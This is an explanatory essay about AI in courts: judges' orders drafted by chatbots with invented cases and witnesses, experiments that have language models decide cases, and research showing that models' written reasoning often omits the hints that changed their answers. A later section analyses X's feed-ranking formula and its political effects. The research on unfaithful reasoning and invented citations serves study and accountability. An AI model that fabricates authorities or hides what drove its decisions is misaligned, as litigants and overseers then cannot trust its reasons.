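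The plaintiffs lost their injunction, though they had done nothing wrong. Los Angeles Times' *Federal appeals court clears way for Mississippi schools to enforce DEI ban* (2026) reports that the law would take effect seven days after the deadline for requesting a rehearing, or after the court refused one. The plaintiffs might have lost the injunction even without the AI errors, because the court also held that Wingate had misapplied Supreme Court precedent. It did not decide whether the law is constitutional.

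The opinion also accused the district court of manipulating the law "apparently to satisfy a policy agenda". The invented plaintiffs and witnesses are poor evidence of that, since they suggest carelessness. Only two of the three judges supported the accusation. The third, Catharina Haynes, joined only the final paragraph, which threw out the injunction and ordered the reassignment.

### New Jersey and Cagliari

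On the day Wingate replaced his order, another federal judge, Julien Neals of New Jersey, withdrew an opinion that misstated the outcomes of earlier cases and contained invented quotations from them. The opinion had let shareholders proceed with a lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix, whose lawyers pointed out the errors. Neals told Grassley that an intern had used ChatGPT. Like Wingate, he said that the text had not gone through his chambers' usual review.

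Neals handled the errors better than Wingate did. He withdrew his opinion, accepting that the question was open again, while Wingate kept the result and changed the text supporting it.

An appeal court in Cagliari, Italy, upheld a ruling even though it contained a chatbot's reply. This can be sensible when the appeal court works through the case itself and finds the result right, because the judgment then rests on the appeal court's reasons. American appeals courts also sometimes uphold a correct result that a judge reached by a bad argument. Upholding such a ruling is riskier when the dispute is about facts, because appeal courts usually don't hear the witnesses again and tend to accept the first judge's findings unless they are clearly wrong. If nobody had spotted the four missing declarations in Mississippi, a higher court might have treated them as evidence.

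### How many judges use AI

Researchers at Northwestern University surveyed a sample of 502 federal judges, and 112 responded. Over 60 per cent of the respondents had used an AI tool in their judicial work, and 22.4 per cent, or about 25 judges, used one weekly or daily.

These figures may not hold for the other 390 judges in the sample. The share of the whole sample that has ever used AI could be anywhere from about 13 per cent, if none of those 390 has, to about 91 per cent, if all of them have. The true share is presumably well inside that range, but it is hard to say whether it is above or below the survey's 60 per cent. That figure could be too high if judges interested in AI were more willing to answer questions about it, or too low if judges who use AI chose not to answer for fear of criticism.

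Judges may also not know how AI is used in their own chambers. Wingate doesn't say in his letter whether he knew about Perplexity before the order went out. He does mention that his staff's citation checker has built-in AI, and a judge could easily forget to count a tool like that as AI use.

### Rules for judges

The federal judiciary issued interim guidance on AI on 31 July 2025, eight days after Wingate and Neals withdrew their texts. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges' Responses Owning Up to AI Use* describes it as general suggestions that allow courts to use and experiment with AI. The guidance recommends that users consider whether to disclose their use of AI, but does not require them to disclose it. Courts in Quebec issued their own guidelines in 2026.

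If the court had been required to disclose its use of AI, the lawyers in Mississippi would have known to look up every citation, and they might have found *Cousins* in the first week. But a notice that a clerk used AI doesn't show which sentences came from it, or whether the reasons a judge signed are the ones that persuaded the judge. Researchers have asked the same question about the reasons given by language models acting as judges.

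A rule about corrections might do more good. Wingate said no policy required him to mark a corrected order as changed in substance. If courts had to keep the original order on the docket, labelled as replaced, the parties and the public could compare the two versions and see what the judge had removed.

Both judges also changed how their chambers work. In Wingate's chambers, a second clerk now independently reviews every draft, and staff print each cited case from the legal database Westlaw and attach it to the final draft. Printing the cases is a good defence against invented ones, because staff won't find them in Westlaw. These checks won't catch an invented witness unless the second clerk also opens the case record. Neals has banned his clerks and interns from drafting opinions or orders with AI. He told Grassley that he'd had a ban before, but had only told his staff about it orally.

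### Why judges rarely face penalties

Courts can fine lawyers who file invented citations. Earlier in 2026, in *Fletcher v. Experian*, the Fifth Circuit explained that it has an inherent power to punish abuse of the judicial process, and observed that the problem of AI-invented citations "shows no sign of abating". It fined the lawyer $2,500, according to 1910 and Beyond's *The Tariff Menace*. Judge Smith, who also sat on that panel, wrote a harsh opinion in the Mississippi case, but it imposes no sanction on Wingate.

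Appeals courts correct rulings, while discipline is a separate process. Anyone can complain about a federal judge's conduct to the chief judge of the circuit, who can dismiss a complaint that only disputes a ruling. Some state judges have faced outside investigators. Dechert reports that a judge in Oklahoma told the State Bureau of Investigation that he had used ChatGPT for research, and that an order he drafted cited two cases that do not exist.

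People harmed by a bad ruling generally can't sue the judge for damages either. In the United States, judicial immunity covers judges' judicial acts, even malicious ones, unless they had no jurisdiction at all. Courts usually extend it to clerks who help with those acts. Judges' immunity is broader than that of many central bankers, which covers only decisions made in good faith. The usual justification is that almost every case has a loser, and judges might rule to avoid trouble if losers could sue them.

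Because judges have immunity, an appeal is the main way to correct their errors, and appeals work best for people with good lawyers. The Mississippi attorney general's staff could compare the order with the record within two days. A tenant fighting eviction without a lawyer may not know that a court order can cite a false precedent, and the landlord's lawyer, having won, has little reason to check.

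## Experiments with language models as judges

Judge Wingate's clerk used a language model to draft an order, but Wingate signed it. Researchers have also had language models decide whole cases. They use cases that human judges have already decided in experiments, so they can compare the models' decisions with the judges'.

### A war-crimes appeal

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a case that 31 American federal judges had decided in an experiment by the legal scholars Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn. The participant acts as an appeal judge reviewing a lower court's decision in a war-crimes case. The four versions of the case varied in whether the defendant seemed sympathetic or unsympathetic and whether the lower court had followed precedent (the earlier rulings that courts are expected to respect) or departed from it. A judge who applied only the law would respond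 to the precedent and ignore how likeable the defendant was.

GPT-4o responded strongly to the precedent and not to sympathy for the defendant, as law students had in the same experiment. Sympathy did influence the human judges, and the precedent had no detectable effect on them.

This evidence that judges disregard the law is weaker than it sounds. A summary on MindBlog's *Decision-making* (2017) describes the precedent as weak, so a judge could reasonably have given it little weight. With 31 judges split across four versions, each version had only about eight, too few to detect anything but a large effect.

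Posner and Saran tried to make GPT-4o behave more like the judges by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and by explicitly telling it to consider sympathy. It would acknowledge the sympathetic facts but dismiss them as legally irrelevant, according to *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary that Posner and Saran had the language model Claude write and then lightly edited.

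They do not conclude that GPT-4o was the better judge. One of their reasons, which the bankruptcy judge Cynthia Norton (2025) quotes and found amusing, is that GPT-4o decided almost exactly as the students did, so it must be worse than the professionals unless students are better judges than professionals. This is a poor argument because students could be right about this appeal even though they are unqualified to be judges for many reasons, such as never having run a trial.

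Posner and Saran's other, better reason is that human judges can depart from a rule when following it would produce a bad result, which they count as a strength. But the experiment does not show that the judges were doing this. They may have been going easier on a likeable defendant rather than refusing to apply an unjust rule, and their votes would look the same either way.

### GPT-5 and the car accident

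In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Posner and Saran ran a second comparison, giving GPT-5 a case that 61 federal judges had already decided. In *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) had given those judges 50 minutes to decide a claim over a car accident. The dispute had links to both Kansas and Nebraska, so the judge first had to choose which state's law applied.

Some judges had to imagine sitting in Wyoming, which applies the law of the place where the accident happened. Others had to imagine sitting in South Dakota, which applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. Suppose two Nebraskans collide in Kansas. The Wyoming judge only has to know where the collision happened, and applies Kansas law. The South Dakota judge has to weigh each state's connections to the dispute, and might well choose Nebraska law because both drivers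 live there. Lawyers call Wyoming's approach a rule and South Dakota's a standard.

GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro followed the law every time, under both the rule and the standard. The human judges' departures from the law had a pattern, although their usually quoted score of 52 per cent is close to what guessing between two states would produce. Many of them awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to cap the damages, as Klerman and Spamann reported in a 2021 version of their paper. If half the versions of a case called for a cap, a judge who always awarded full compensation would be right half the time without guessing. In a summary posted by Lutzi (2023) on a blog about conflicts between legal systems, Klerman and Spamann add that judges who were supposed to apply South Dakota's standard tended to choose the law of the place of the accident.

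These 61 judges showed no bias towards the more sympathetic party, so the idea that judges follow their sympathies while models follow the law depends heavily on the smaller war-crimes experiment.

Posner and Saran again leave open whether perfect obedience to the law makes a model a better or worse judge than a human. Like Klerman and Spamann, they count every departure from the law as an error, but they point out that a standard exists to give judges discretion, so some of these "errors" may be judges using it. The task also favoured the model, because it had a textbook answer and no witnesses to assess. The original experiment had been public since 2021, so GPT-5's training data may have included it.

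### Law against fairness

The two American experiments could suggest that language models are inherently formalist. Posner and Saran write in their summary that this tendency is deeply embedded in GPT-4o's architecture. Katz and Zamir (2026) found a stranger result in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, a study published by Bar-Ilan University in Israel. In six experiments, they compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, using about 50,000 decisions on short written cases in which following the rule conflicted with doing justice.

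The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and ignored the rules when told to do justice. For example, if someone filed an appeal one day after a 30-day deadline because she was in hospital, a model told to apply the law would reject it. A model told to be fair would accept it, and might also accept an appeal filed a year late, which most people would not. So the formalism comes at least partly from the instructions, and whoever writes the prompt strongly influences the outcome. Asking the models to consider sympathy, or to predict what judges would do, made them somewhat less rigid, but they stayed far more rigid than people.

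Katz and Zamir also found that the models' answers varied far less than people's. This is mostly good, because the outcome of a case should not depend on which judge hears it. But when 40 out of 100 judges disagree with the rest, the split is a sign that the question is hard, and that sign is missing when a model gives the same answer 100 times.

Consistency is also easy to mistake for accuracy. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), a study of criminal sentencing, used the judges' average sentence as its benchmark because nobody knows the correct one. Every model was closer to that average than the judges were. The study infers that the models would also be closer to any plausible correct sentence, which doesn't follow. If three judges propose two, four and six years and the model proposes three, the model is one year from the average of four, while the judges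 are on average 1.3 years from it. But if the correct sentence is six years, the model is off by three years and the judges by only two on average.

Models are not always consistent, either. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) repeatedly asked several older models identically worded questions drawn from real court cases, and the answers changed between runs. Claude 3.5 was more stable than OpenAI's o1, which was more stable than GPT-4o. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 picked the side that had won in court only slightly more often than chance. Disputes that reach a published ruling tend to be close, and a model's answers may vary on those even if it answers a simple written case the same way every time.

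Models also don't reliably ignore irrelevant facts. In *LLMs as Simulated Jurors*, the models, like human participants, were biased against white defendants when judging guilt. They also rated guilt as more likely when the accuser had come forward sooner, which hardly affected the human participants. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) tested simulated jurors with different backgrounds and found that their verdicts depended on ideology and on affinity with the defendant. Some of this effect is unsurprising, since the researchers had assigned the jurors their profiles.

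### Do the written reasons show what moved the model?

In Katz and Zamir's study, requiring language models to give reasons had little effect on their decisions, in contrast to people's. Reading a model's reasons may therefore not be a reliable safeguard against irrelevant facts swaying its decision. A person who has to write an opinion may find that the argument doesn't work and change her mind. If a model's answer stays the same, the arguments may already have been factored into it, or the reasons may just be text that fits an answer the model would have given anyway. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is correct.

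Eric Posner made the same point in a lecture in April 2026. Models produce plausible legal arguments, he said, but "it's not clear that the reasons are the motivations for their actual decisions", as reported in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

Computer scientists have a standard test for this, which works by planting a hint.

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
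2. Ask again with a hint added, for example that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C.
3. Keep only the questions on which the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint.

If a model switches to the hinted answer on 200 questions and mentions the hint on 50 of them, it has disclosed the hint's influence 25 per cent of the time. On the other 150, its reasoning leaves out the hint that changed its answer.

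In an early version of this test, from 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues showed models example questions whose correct answer was always "A". The models then leaned towards "A" on new questions and justified it with arguments that hardly ever mentioned the pattern. Those models wrote out their reasoning only when asked. Newer "reasoning" models are trained to work through a problem in writing before they answer, so one might expect the text to be a better record of how they reached the answer.

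Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), at the AI company Anthropic, tested two reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. One kind of hint stated that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer. Claude disclosed using this hint in 41 per cent of cases and R1 in 19 per cent. Both models date from early 2025, so these rates may not apply to current models.

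The planted hints may also make models' stated reasoning look less faithful than it is in ordinary use. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) tested models without such hints. They asked pairs of questions, such as whether one river is longer than another and then the same question with the rivers swapped. Sometimes a model answered yes to both, or no to both, and gave a plausible argument each time. GPT-4o mini contradicted itself this way in 13 per cent of pairs, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in only 0.04 per cent when it reasoned before answering.

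The two results are compatible, because a model can report its reasons fairly well when the question determines the answer and badly when something else does. The second situation is the one a court would worry about. The tests also examined the model's working, but a litigant would normally see only the finished opinion.

### A tenant's deposit

In an invented case, a tenant sues her landlord for an $1,800 deposit, which he kept because of a burn on the kitchen worktop. She says the burn was there when she moved in. He has an inspection form from that day, which she signed, that records no damage. She has a text message from her first week that complains of "marks in the kitchen". One of the documents mentions that she lives on disability benefits, which has no bearing on who burnt the worktop.

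A language model decides for the landlord. Its opinion states the law correctly and describes both documents accurately. It reasons that a signed form made for this purpose outweighs a vague message, and it does not mention the benefits.

An appeal judge who reads the opinion will find nothing wrong with it. Every quotation is genuine and every case exists, so it would pass the checks that exposed Wingate's order. A sensible judge could reach the same conclusion or the opposite one. The model could have written an equally good opinion for the tenant, because she complained before there was any dispute and people sign inspection forms without examining every surface.

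To find the error, someone has to rerun the case. An auditor changes one sentence in the file, so that the tenant has a salary of the same amount instead of benefits, and leaves everything else alone. She then runs each version 100 times:

| | Landlord wins | Tenant wins |
|---|---|---|
| Tenant receives benefits | 70 | 30 |
| Tenant receives a salary | 40 | 60 |

If the source of her income made no difference, chance would produce a gap of more than about 14 points only one time in 20. A gap of 30 points is therefore strong evidence that the benefits affected the decision, even if none of the 200 opinions mentions them.

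The repetition matters because of the instability described above. If the model ruled for the landlord 60 per cent of the time whatever the file said about the tenant's income, two runs would disagree 48 per cent of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). A tenant who reran her case once and won would therefore have almost no evidence that her income had affected the ruling.

The method finds only the facts that somebody thinks of changing. If the auditor tries 20 irrelevant facts with the same one-in-20 threshold, she should expect about one false alarm, so she would have to repeat the test on any fact that seems to matter. The result justifies sending the case to someone else, but it doesn't prove that this tenant should have won, since the model ruled against her in 40 runs out of 100 even when she had a salary.

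The court would also have to keep a record of the exact file, the instructions and the version of the model, and the vendor would have to keep that version running. Existing practice falls well short of this. In a 2024 insurance case, the federal appeals judge Kevin Newsom asked chatbots whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping", and described the exchange in a separate opinion. Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman argue in *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help* that his result was less robust than it seemed and that he documented it poorly. They blame the chat window, which shows one answer and hides how much the answers vary. They recommend software that runs a question many times, displays the answers side by side and saves them all.

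### Human judges rationalise too

None of this is unique to machines. The retired federal judge Richard Posner, Eric Posner's father, says that the law rarely dictates the result in a hard case. According to *Judge Richard Posner, profiled by Lincoln Caplan* (2015), he thinks judges then "fall back on their priors" and use legal language to hide their real reasons. Nielsen and colleagues cite an experiment by Spamann and others in which an arbitrary number affected the sentences that participants chose at least as much as precedent did. They also cite a study by John Zhuang Liu and Xueyao Li of a court in Shenzhen, China, where judges decide a case first and then have a language model write the justification. Liu and Li warn that judges easily overlook mistakes in an argument for a decision they have already made.

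Hidden influences are still easier to find in a model than in a human judge, because researchers can rerun the model with the tenant's income changed. But courts also have ways to limit the damage from hidden influences on a judge without discovering them, and these work less well for a model.

Appeals help partly because the appeal judges are different people who may not share the first judge's prejudices. If the appeal goes to another copy of the same model, the same irrelevant fact is likely to have the same effect. A different company's model might do better, though the two may share some biases if they learned from much the same text. An appeal to human judges avoids this problem, but they would be reading an opinion in which nothing looks wrong.

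Precedent constrains a human judge even when her stated reasons are insincere. Once she has written that a signed form outweighs a text message, the next tenant with a signed form can cite that ruling, and she has to follow it or explain why the new case is different. A model will not take its earlier opinion into account unless someone puts it in the file, and it is uncertain how much that would help. GPT-4o responded strongly to precedent in the war-crimes case, whereas Katz and Zamir found that providing precedents had little effect. Perhaps their models were already following the rule so closely that precedents could make little difference.

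Human judges also bear more personal responsibility than models do. They are hard to punish, but a senator could write to Wingate, an appeals court could take his case away, and he had a reputation to lose. A model has no career, and the people who could answer for it, such as its developer or the court that bought it, did not decide the case. *Generative Misinterpretation* (Grimmelmann et al., 2026) argues that putting legal words on a page does not make a legitimate interpretation of the law. People usually accept judges' opinions because they believe the judges worked in a principled way from the legal materials to a conclusion. *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* (Ebrahimi Afrouzi, 2024) objects even to an AI judge that always predicts correctly what a good human judge would decide, because its predictions would come from correlations in legal texts.

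That seems too strict for a dispute over $1,800, where a cheap and accurate decision may be worth more to the tenant than one from the right source. When a case is very close, though, Eric Posner wants a person to "flip the coin so we can argue about it". He expects that AI may take hold first in private arbitration, for which the American Arbitration Association has developed a platform. Arbitrators' decisions are usually confidential, generally set no precedent, and can be challenged in court only on narrow grounds. A party who suspects that an irrelevant fact made her lose could do little there except rerun the case, and only if the arbitration contract gave her access to the model and the file.

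## X's feed and the public's political priorities

On X, formerly Twitter, a feed algorithm selects and orders the posts each user sees, leaving out nearly everything it could have shown. A tenant who loses a court case knows that someone has decided against her, but a user of X never learns what the algorithm left out. If she sees ten posts about immigration for every one about housing, she may come to think immigration is the more urgent problem, although nobody has argued this to her.

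This kind of influence is called agenda-setting. It affects which issues the public and politicians treat as important, as distinct from their opinions on those issues. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw named it in *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972). During the 1968 presidential campaign, they asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, which issues mattered most, and measured how much attention each issue got in the newspapers, news magazines and television programmes available there. On the five main issues, which included foreign policy and law and order, the voters' emphasis matched the media's almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.967.

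Five issues is a small sample, and editors may have covered what voters already cared about. In the early 1980s, Shanto Iyengar, Mark Peters and Donald Kinder tested the direction of the effect by showing people edited television newscasts for a week. Viewers whose newscasts included extra stories about weaknesses in American defence came to rate defence as a more important problem.

McCombs and Shaw could measure the news voters read by buying the same newspaper. X shows each user a different feed, so an outsider can't see what the public is seeing.

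### How the feed scores a post

The documentation that X (2026) published with its code in May describes how the "For You" feed, the default one, comes about. The software first collects candidates, both recent posts from accounts the user follows and posts by strangers that resemble things she has reacted to before. In the 2025 version there were about 1,700 of them, according to Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*. It drops posts she has already seen or whose authors she has blocked. A machine-learned model then uses her past behaviour to estimate how likely she is to like each remaining post, reply to it, repost it, report it and so on. The software combines these estimates into a score:

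score = the sum, over all reactions, of (weight of the reaction × predicted probability of the reaction).

It sorts the posts by score, keeps the highest and checks them once more for things like spam and violence.

The weights Twitter published in 2023 included 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost and 13.5 for a reply, according to *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026). *X just open sourced its algorithm* gives 75 for a reply that the post's author then reacts to and about −369 for a report. This example leaves out a few other weights, such as the one for visiting the author's profile.

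Suppose the posts X could show one user include a newspaper's report on a city's housing budget and an activist's post accusing the government of losing control of the border. The probabilities in this example are invented.

| Reaction | Weight | News report | Activist's post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 6% → 0.030 | 4% → 0.020 |
| Repost | 1 | 1% → 0.010 | 1% → 0.010 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 0.5% → 0.068 | 3% → 0.405 |
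| Reply that the author reacts to | 75 | 0% → 0 | 0.4% → 0.300 |
| Report | −369 | 0% → 0 | 0.02% → −0.074 |
| Score | | 0.108 | 0.661 |

The activist's post scores six times as high, although this user is less likely to like it. A furious reply counts as much as a friendly one. If the predicted chance of her reporting the post were one in 500 instead of one in 5,000, the post would score just below zero and she would probably never see it.

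X has since changed the weights. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post based on an AI-assisted reading of the August 2026 code, reports that a like still counts 0.5 but a reply now counts only 5, or 20 if the post is an original one and its author and the user follow each other. Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow keep three quarters of their score.

### What X's published code leaves out

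Twitter first published its code on 31 March 2023, five months after Elon Musk bought the company. It withheld the training data and the trained models, citing safety and privacy, according to *Twitter’s Recommendation Algorithm* (2023), a collection of early reactions. The weights were also missing from the main code, where *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works* found placeholders set to zero. It took the real values from a separate repository.

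Readers have drawn wrong conclusions from the weights in Twitter's ranking formula. One reaction in *Twitter’s Recommendation Algorithm* was that users should aim for likes, because a like multiplied a post's score by 30 and a reply by only 1. According to Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*, Twitter's engineers answered that those numbers predated Musk and replaced them with newer weights, under which a reply counts 27 times as much as a like. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, then valued a reply at 27 *reposts*, twice the published figure. From the 2026 weights, −234 for a report and 0.5 for a like, people wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. JOPR explains that the weights multiply the chance that a particular viewer will report or like the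 post, not the number of reports or likes it has already received.

Readers of the 2023 code also found labels such as "author_is_elon" and "author_is_republican", which some took as proof that the feed favoured certain people. Twitter said it used the labels only to measure whose posts were appearing, and deleted them. The labels alone don't show whether the feed favoured anyone, because a company would need to know an author's party either to favour that party or to check the feed for bias.

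Bekavac and Mayer made the most systematic attempt to learn from the code. They examined the 2025 release, about 615,000 lines long, by tracing each decision in the finished timeline back to whatever produced it. In 13 places they reached a model, service, list or setting that X had not published. For some components they could read the whole calculation, such as the one that scores an account's reputation from 0 to 100. For others they could see the calculation but not the values X runs it with. For the labels that Grok, the language model of Musk's company xAI, attaches to posts, they could see only that the code requests them. Most of what determines which posts X filters out and how it ranks the rest was in the least visible categories. The release also contained code from 2023 that the current system no longer ran but that readers could mistake for part of it.

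X published the source code for a new system on 20 January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026), and Musk promised updates every four weeks. A model based on Grok now does nearly all the ranking, and X says it has removed every feature that engineers used to define by hand. The structure became easier to follow, but heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* noted that it remained unclear how the algorithm judges content. The May update added a small trained model that anyone can run, but not the weights of the model that ranks X's feed.

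X released the weights and the filtering code on 13 August, according to Antipov (2026) in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*. It still withholds the systems that use Grok to predict whether a post breaks its rules, because it fears that spammers would learn to evade them, according to Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*. X is also testing a page where some users can look up the labels that limit the reach of their posts.

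X now discloses far more than the company behind COMPAS does, but users still can't recompute a post's score, because they don't know what probabilities the model assigned to them. A defendant in Dane County, by contrast, can add up his own points from the Public Safety Assessment's published table. X's users also have to trust that X runs the code it publishes. Musk promised in July 2026 to let outside reviewers check this, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). Business Standard reports that outside researchers reviewed the code before the August release, but reading the code does not show what runs on X's servers.

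### Seven weeks with the algorithm on or off

The best evidence of how the feed affects people's politics came from an experiment that didn't rely on X's code or cooperation. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between the algorithmic feed and a chronological one, which showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) used this choice to run the experiment in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*. They recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov, randomly assigned each to one of the two feeds, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. At the end, 4,965 of them completed a survey.

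Of the participants, 3,759 had been using the algorithmic feed and 1,206 the chronological one, so the researchers could run two experiments at once. Among the chronological users, they compared those who had to switch the algorithm on with those who stayed on the chronological feed. Among the algorithmic users, they compared those who had to switch it off with those who kept it. The table shows the differences in percentage points.

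| | Switching on | Switching off |
|---|---|---|
| Priority given to issues Republicans favour | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows conservative accounts | +3.7 | +0.2 |
| Uses X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |

All the effects of switching on are statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching off are.

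The first row relates most closely to agenda-setting. Participants ranked policy areas by priority, and the researchers measured how far they favoured issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. The average was 37.8 per cent for people who stayed on the chronological feed and 42.5 per cent for those who switched the algorithm on. The measure moves in steps of a third, so a rise of 4.7 points is equivalent to about one person in seven moving up one step. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.7 to 8.7 points, so the direction of the effect is fairly clear but its size is uncertain.

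The other group's result is evidence that switching the algorithm off doesn't simply reverse the effect of switching it on. A full reversal would have lowered priorities by about 4.7 points, but the published figures imply a confidence interval of roughly −1 to +3, which excludes a fall that large.

Views on Trump and Ukraine also shifted, so the algorithm affected people's opinions as well as their priorities. Users did not become more likely to call themselves Republicans or come to dislike the other party more. To avoid singling out chance results, Gauthier and colleagues also combined all the questions on policy and current events into one index. It rose by 0.12 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to ahead of about 55 people in 100. In *Does X's Algorithm Push Politics to the Right?*, a summary from one of the universities involved, Costa calls changes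 of this size small but meaningful, which seems fair for a seven-week period.

The change seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly shifted. The sample was too small to be sure of this.

### What users saw, and whom they followed

Some participants installed a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each feed, so that what each person would see with and without the algorithm could be compared. The researchers classified more than 268,000 posts from each feed with the help of a language model.

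News organisations wrote 26.7 per cent of the posts in the chronological feeds and 11.3 per cent of those in the algorithmic feeds. After adjusting for differences between users, their posts appeared 58 per cent less often in the algorithmic feeds. Posts by political activists appeared 27 per cent more often, entertainment posts 21 per cent, conservative posts 20 per cent and liberal posts 3 per cent. Posts in the algorithmic feeds averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feeds.

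A formula that rewards predicted reactions would produce roughly this result if news reports get fewer reactions than activists' posts do. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University in Rome, says he thinks the algorithm promotes whatever engages people, which in that place and period happened to be conservative. Older evidence supports him. In a study published in 2022, Ferenc Huszár and colleagues used as a comparison group accounts that Twitter had kept on a chronological feed since it introduced the algorithm in 2016. They found that in six of seven countries, the algorithm had amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left before Musk owned the company. This doesn't rule out that he later pushed the feed further in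 the same direction. Gauthier and colleagues say that the effects depend on the preferences of a platform's owner.

The algorithm also changed whom people followed. Those who switched it on were more likely to follow conservative activists, and those who switched it off kept following the accounts they already had. A chronological feed shows posts from followed accounts, so the algorithm still affects what people see after they switch it off. The chronological feeds of people who had spent the seven weeks with the algorithm on contained 60 per cent more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched.

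That comparison rests on the few hundred people who ran the extension at the end. Following accounts probably doesn't fully explain the lasting effect, since the share of people who followed any conservative account rose only from 8.0 to 11.7 per cent. People who have decided that crime is the country's biggest problem may also keep thinking so after the posts about it stop. The study sorts posts by political leaning and type of account, and doesn't show whether people whose concern about immigration grew had seen more posts about it.

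### How far the result reaches

The experiment covered one platform during one summer, a year before Musk endorsed Trump. All the participants used X at least several times a month, and people who seldom open it would presumably react less. Nobody knows whether the effect grows or fades over the years.

The researchers relied on most participants' own reports of whether they had kept to the assigned feed, and 85 per cent said they mostly or always did. The extension confirmed that 89 per cent of the people who ran it had kept to theirs. People who ignored their assignment would tend to make the two groups more alike, so they probably made the measured effect too small. People who had to change feeds dropped out slightly more often than those who did not (22.7 against 20.9 per cent), but the main findings held up when the researchers calculated how much this could have distorted the results.

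The contrast between switching the algorithm on and switching it off is harder to interpret, because chance did not decide who started on which feed. People on the chronological feed had chosen to leave the default, and they were a little older, more educated and more interested in news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the data so that the two groups matched on such characteristics, and the contrast remained. But people who want control over what they read may also react differently to a feed they can't control, and no survey question measured that. This makes it less certain why switching the algorithm off had no effect, but it doesn't weaken the finding that switching it on shifted opinions among people who started without it.

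### Facebook in 2020 and a reordered X

Before this study, the best evidence suggested that feed algorithms had no effect on political attitudes. During the 2020 American election, Andrew Guess and colleagues ran an experiment with Meta on about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users. They randomly chose some users to get a chronological feed for three months, while the rest kept the algorithmic one. Those with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political posts, but the researchers detected no change in their political attitudes or in how they felt about the other party.

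The Meta experiment tested only what happens when people leave an algorithm. Its participants had used Facebook's algorithm for years and had built up their lists of friends and pages under it. Switching the algorithm off did not change people's attitudes in either the Meta experiment or the X experiment. The X experiment also tested the effect of switching the algorithm on, which the Meta experiment could not do.

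Other differences may matter too, since X is more political than Facebook and its owner has different aims. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that Meta had changed Facebook's algorithm during the study in a way that reduced misinformation, so the ordinary feed used for comparison was less typical than it seemed. Gauthier and colleagues also cite a 2018 experiment in which people who deactivated Facebook became less polarised. This fits the explanation that the accounts people follow carry the algorithm's influence, since leaving a platform cuts people off from those accounts as well.

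In a third experiment, run on X during the 2024 campaign and published in Science in 2025, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues gave 1,256 people a browser extension that reordered their algorithmic feeds for ten days. A language model picked out posts that expressed hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes, and the extension moved them up for some participants and down for others. Seeing fewer of these posts warmed people's feelings towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale, and seeing more cooled them by a similar amount.

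This can be reconciled with Gauthier and colleagues' finding of no change in feelings towards the other party, because the two studies differed in what they changed and when they measured it. Switching on a whole algorithm brings in more activists, including those on the user's own side, but also more entertainment, which may cancel out some of the activists' effect. Piccardi and colleagues changed one part of the feed and held the rest constant. They also asked about feelings within days, whereas the X survey came after weeks.

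The reordering experiment also helps address the doubt about personality. Its participants were using the algorithmic feed, and they responded when its contents changed. If switching the algorithm off has no effect on such users, it can't be because nothing in a feed affects them. However, feelings about a party and priorities among issues may work differently.

### From users' priorities to politicians' agendas

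About 21 per cent of American adults say they use X. Even if all of them had reacted like the participants who switched the algorithm on, the average priority given to Republican-favoured issues among all adults would have risen by only about one point. Belén Laspra, a philosopher at the University of Oviedo, argues in the Science Media Centre Spain article that X matters more than the size of its audience suggests, because journalists and politicians use it heavily and carry what they see there into newspapers and parliaments.

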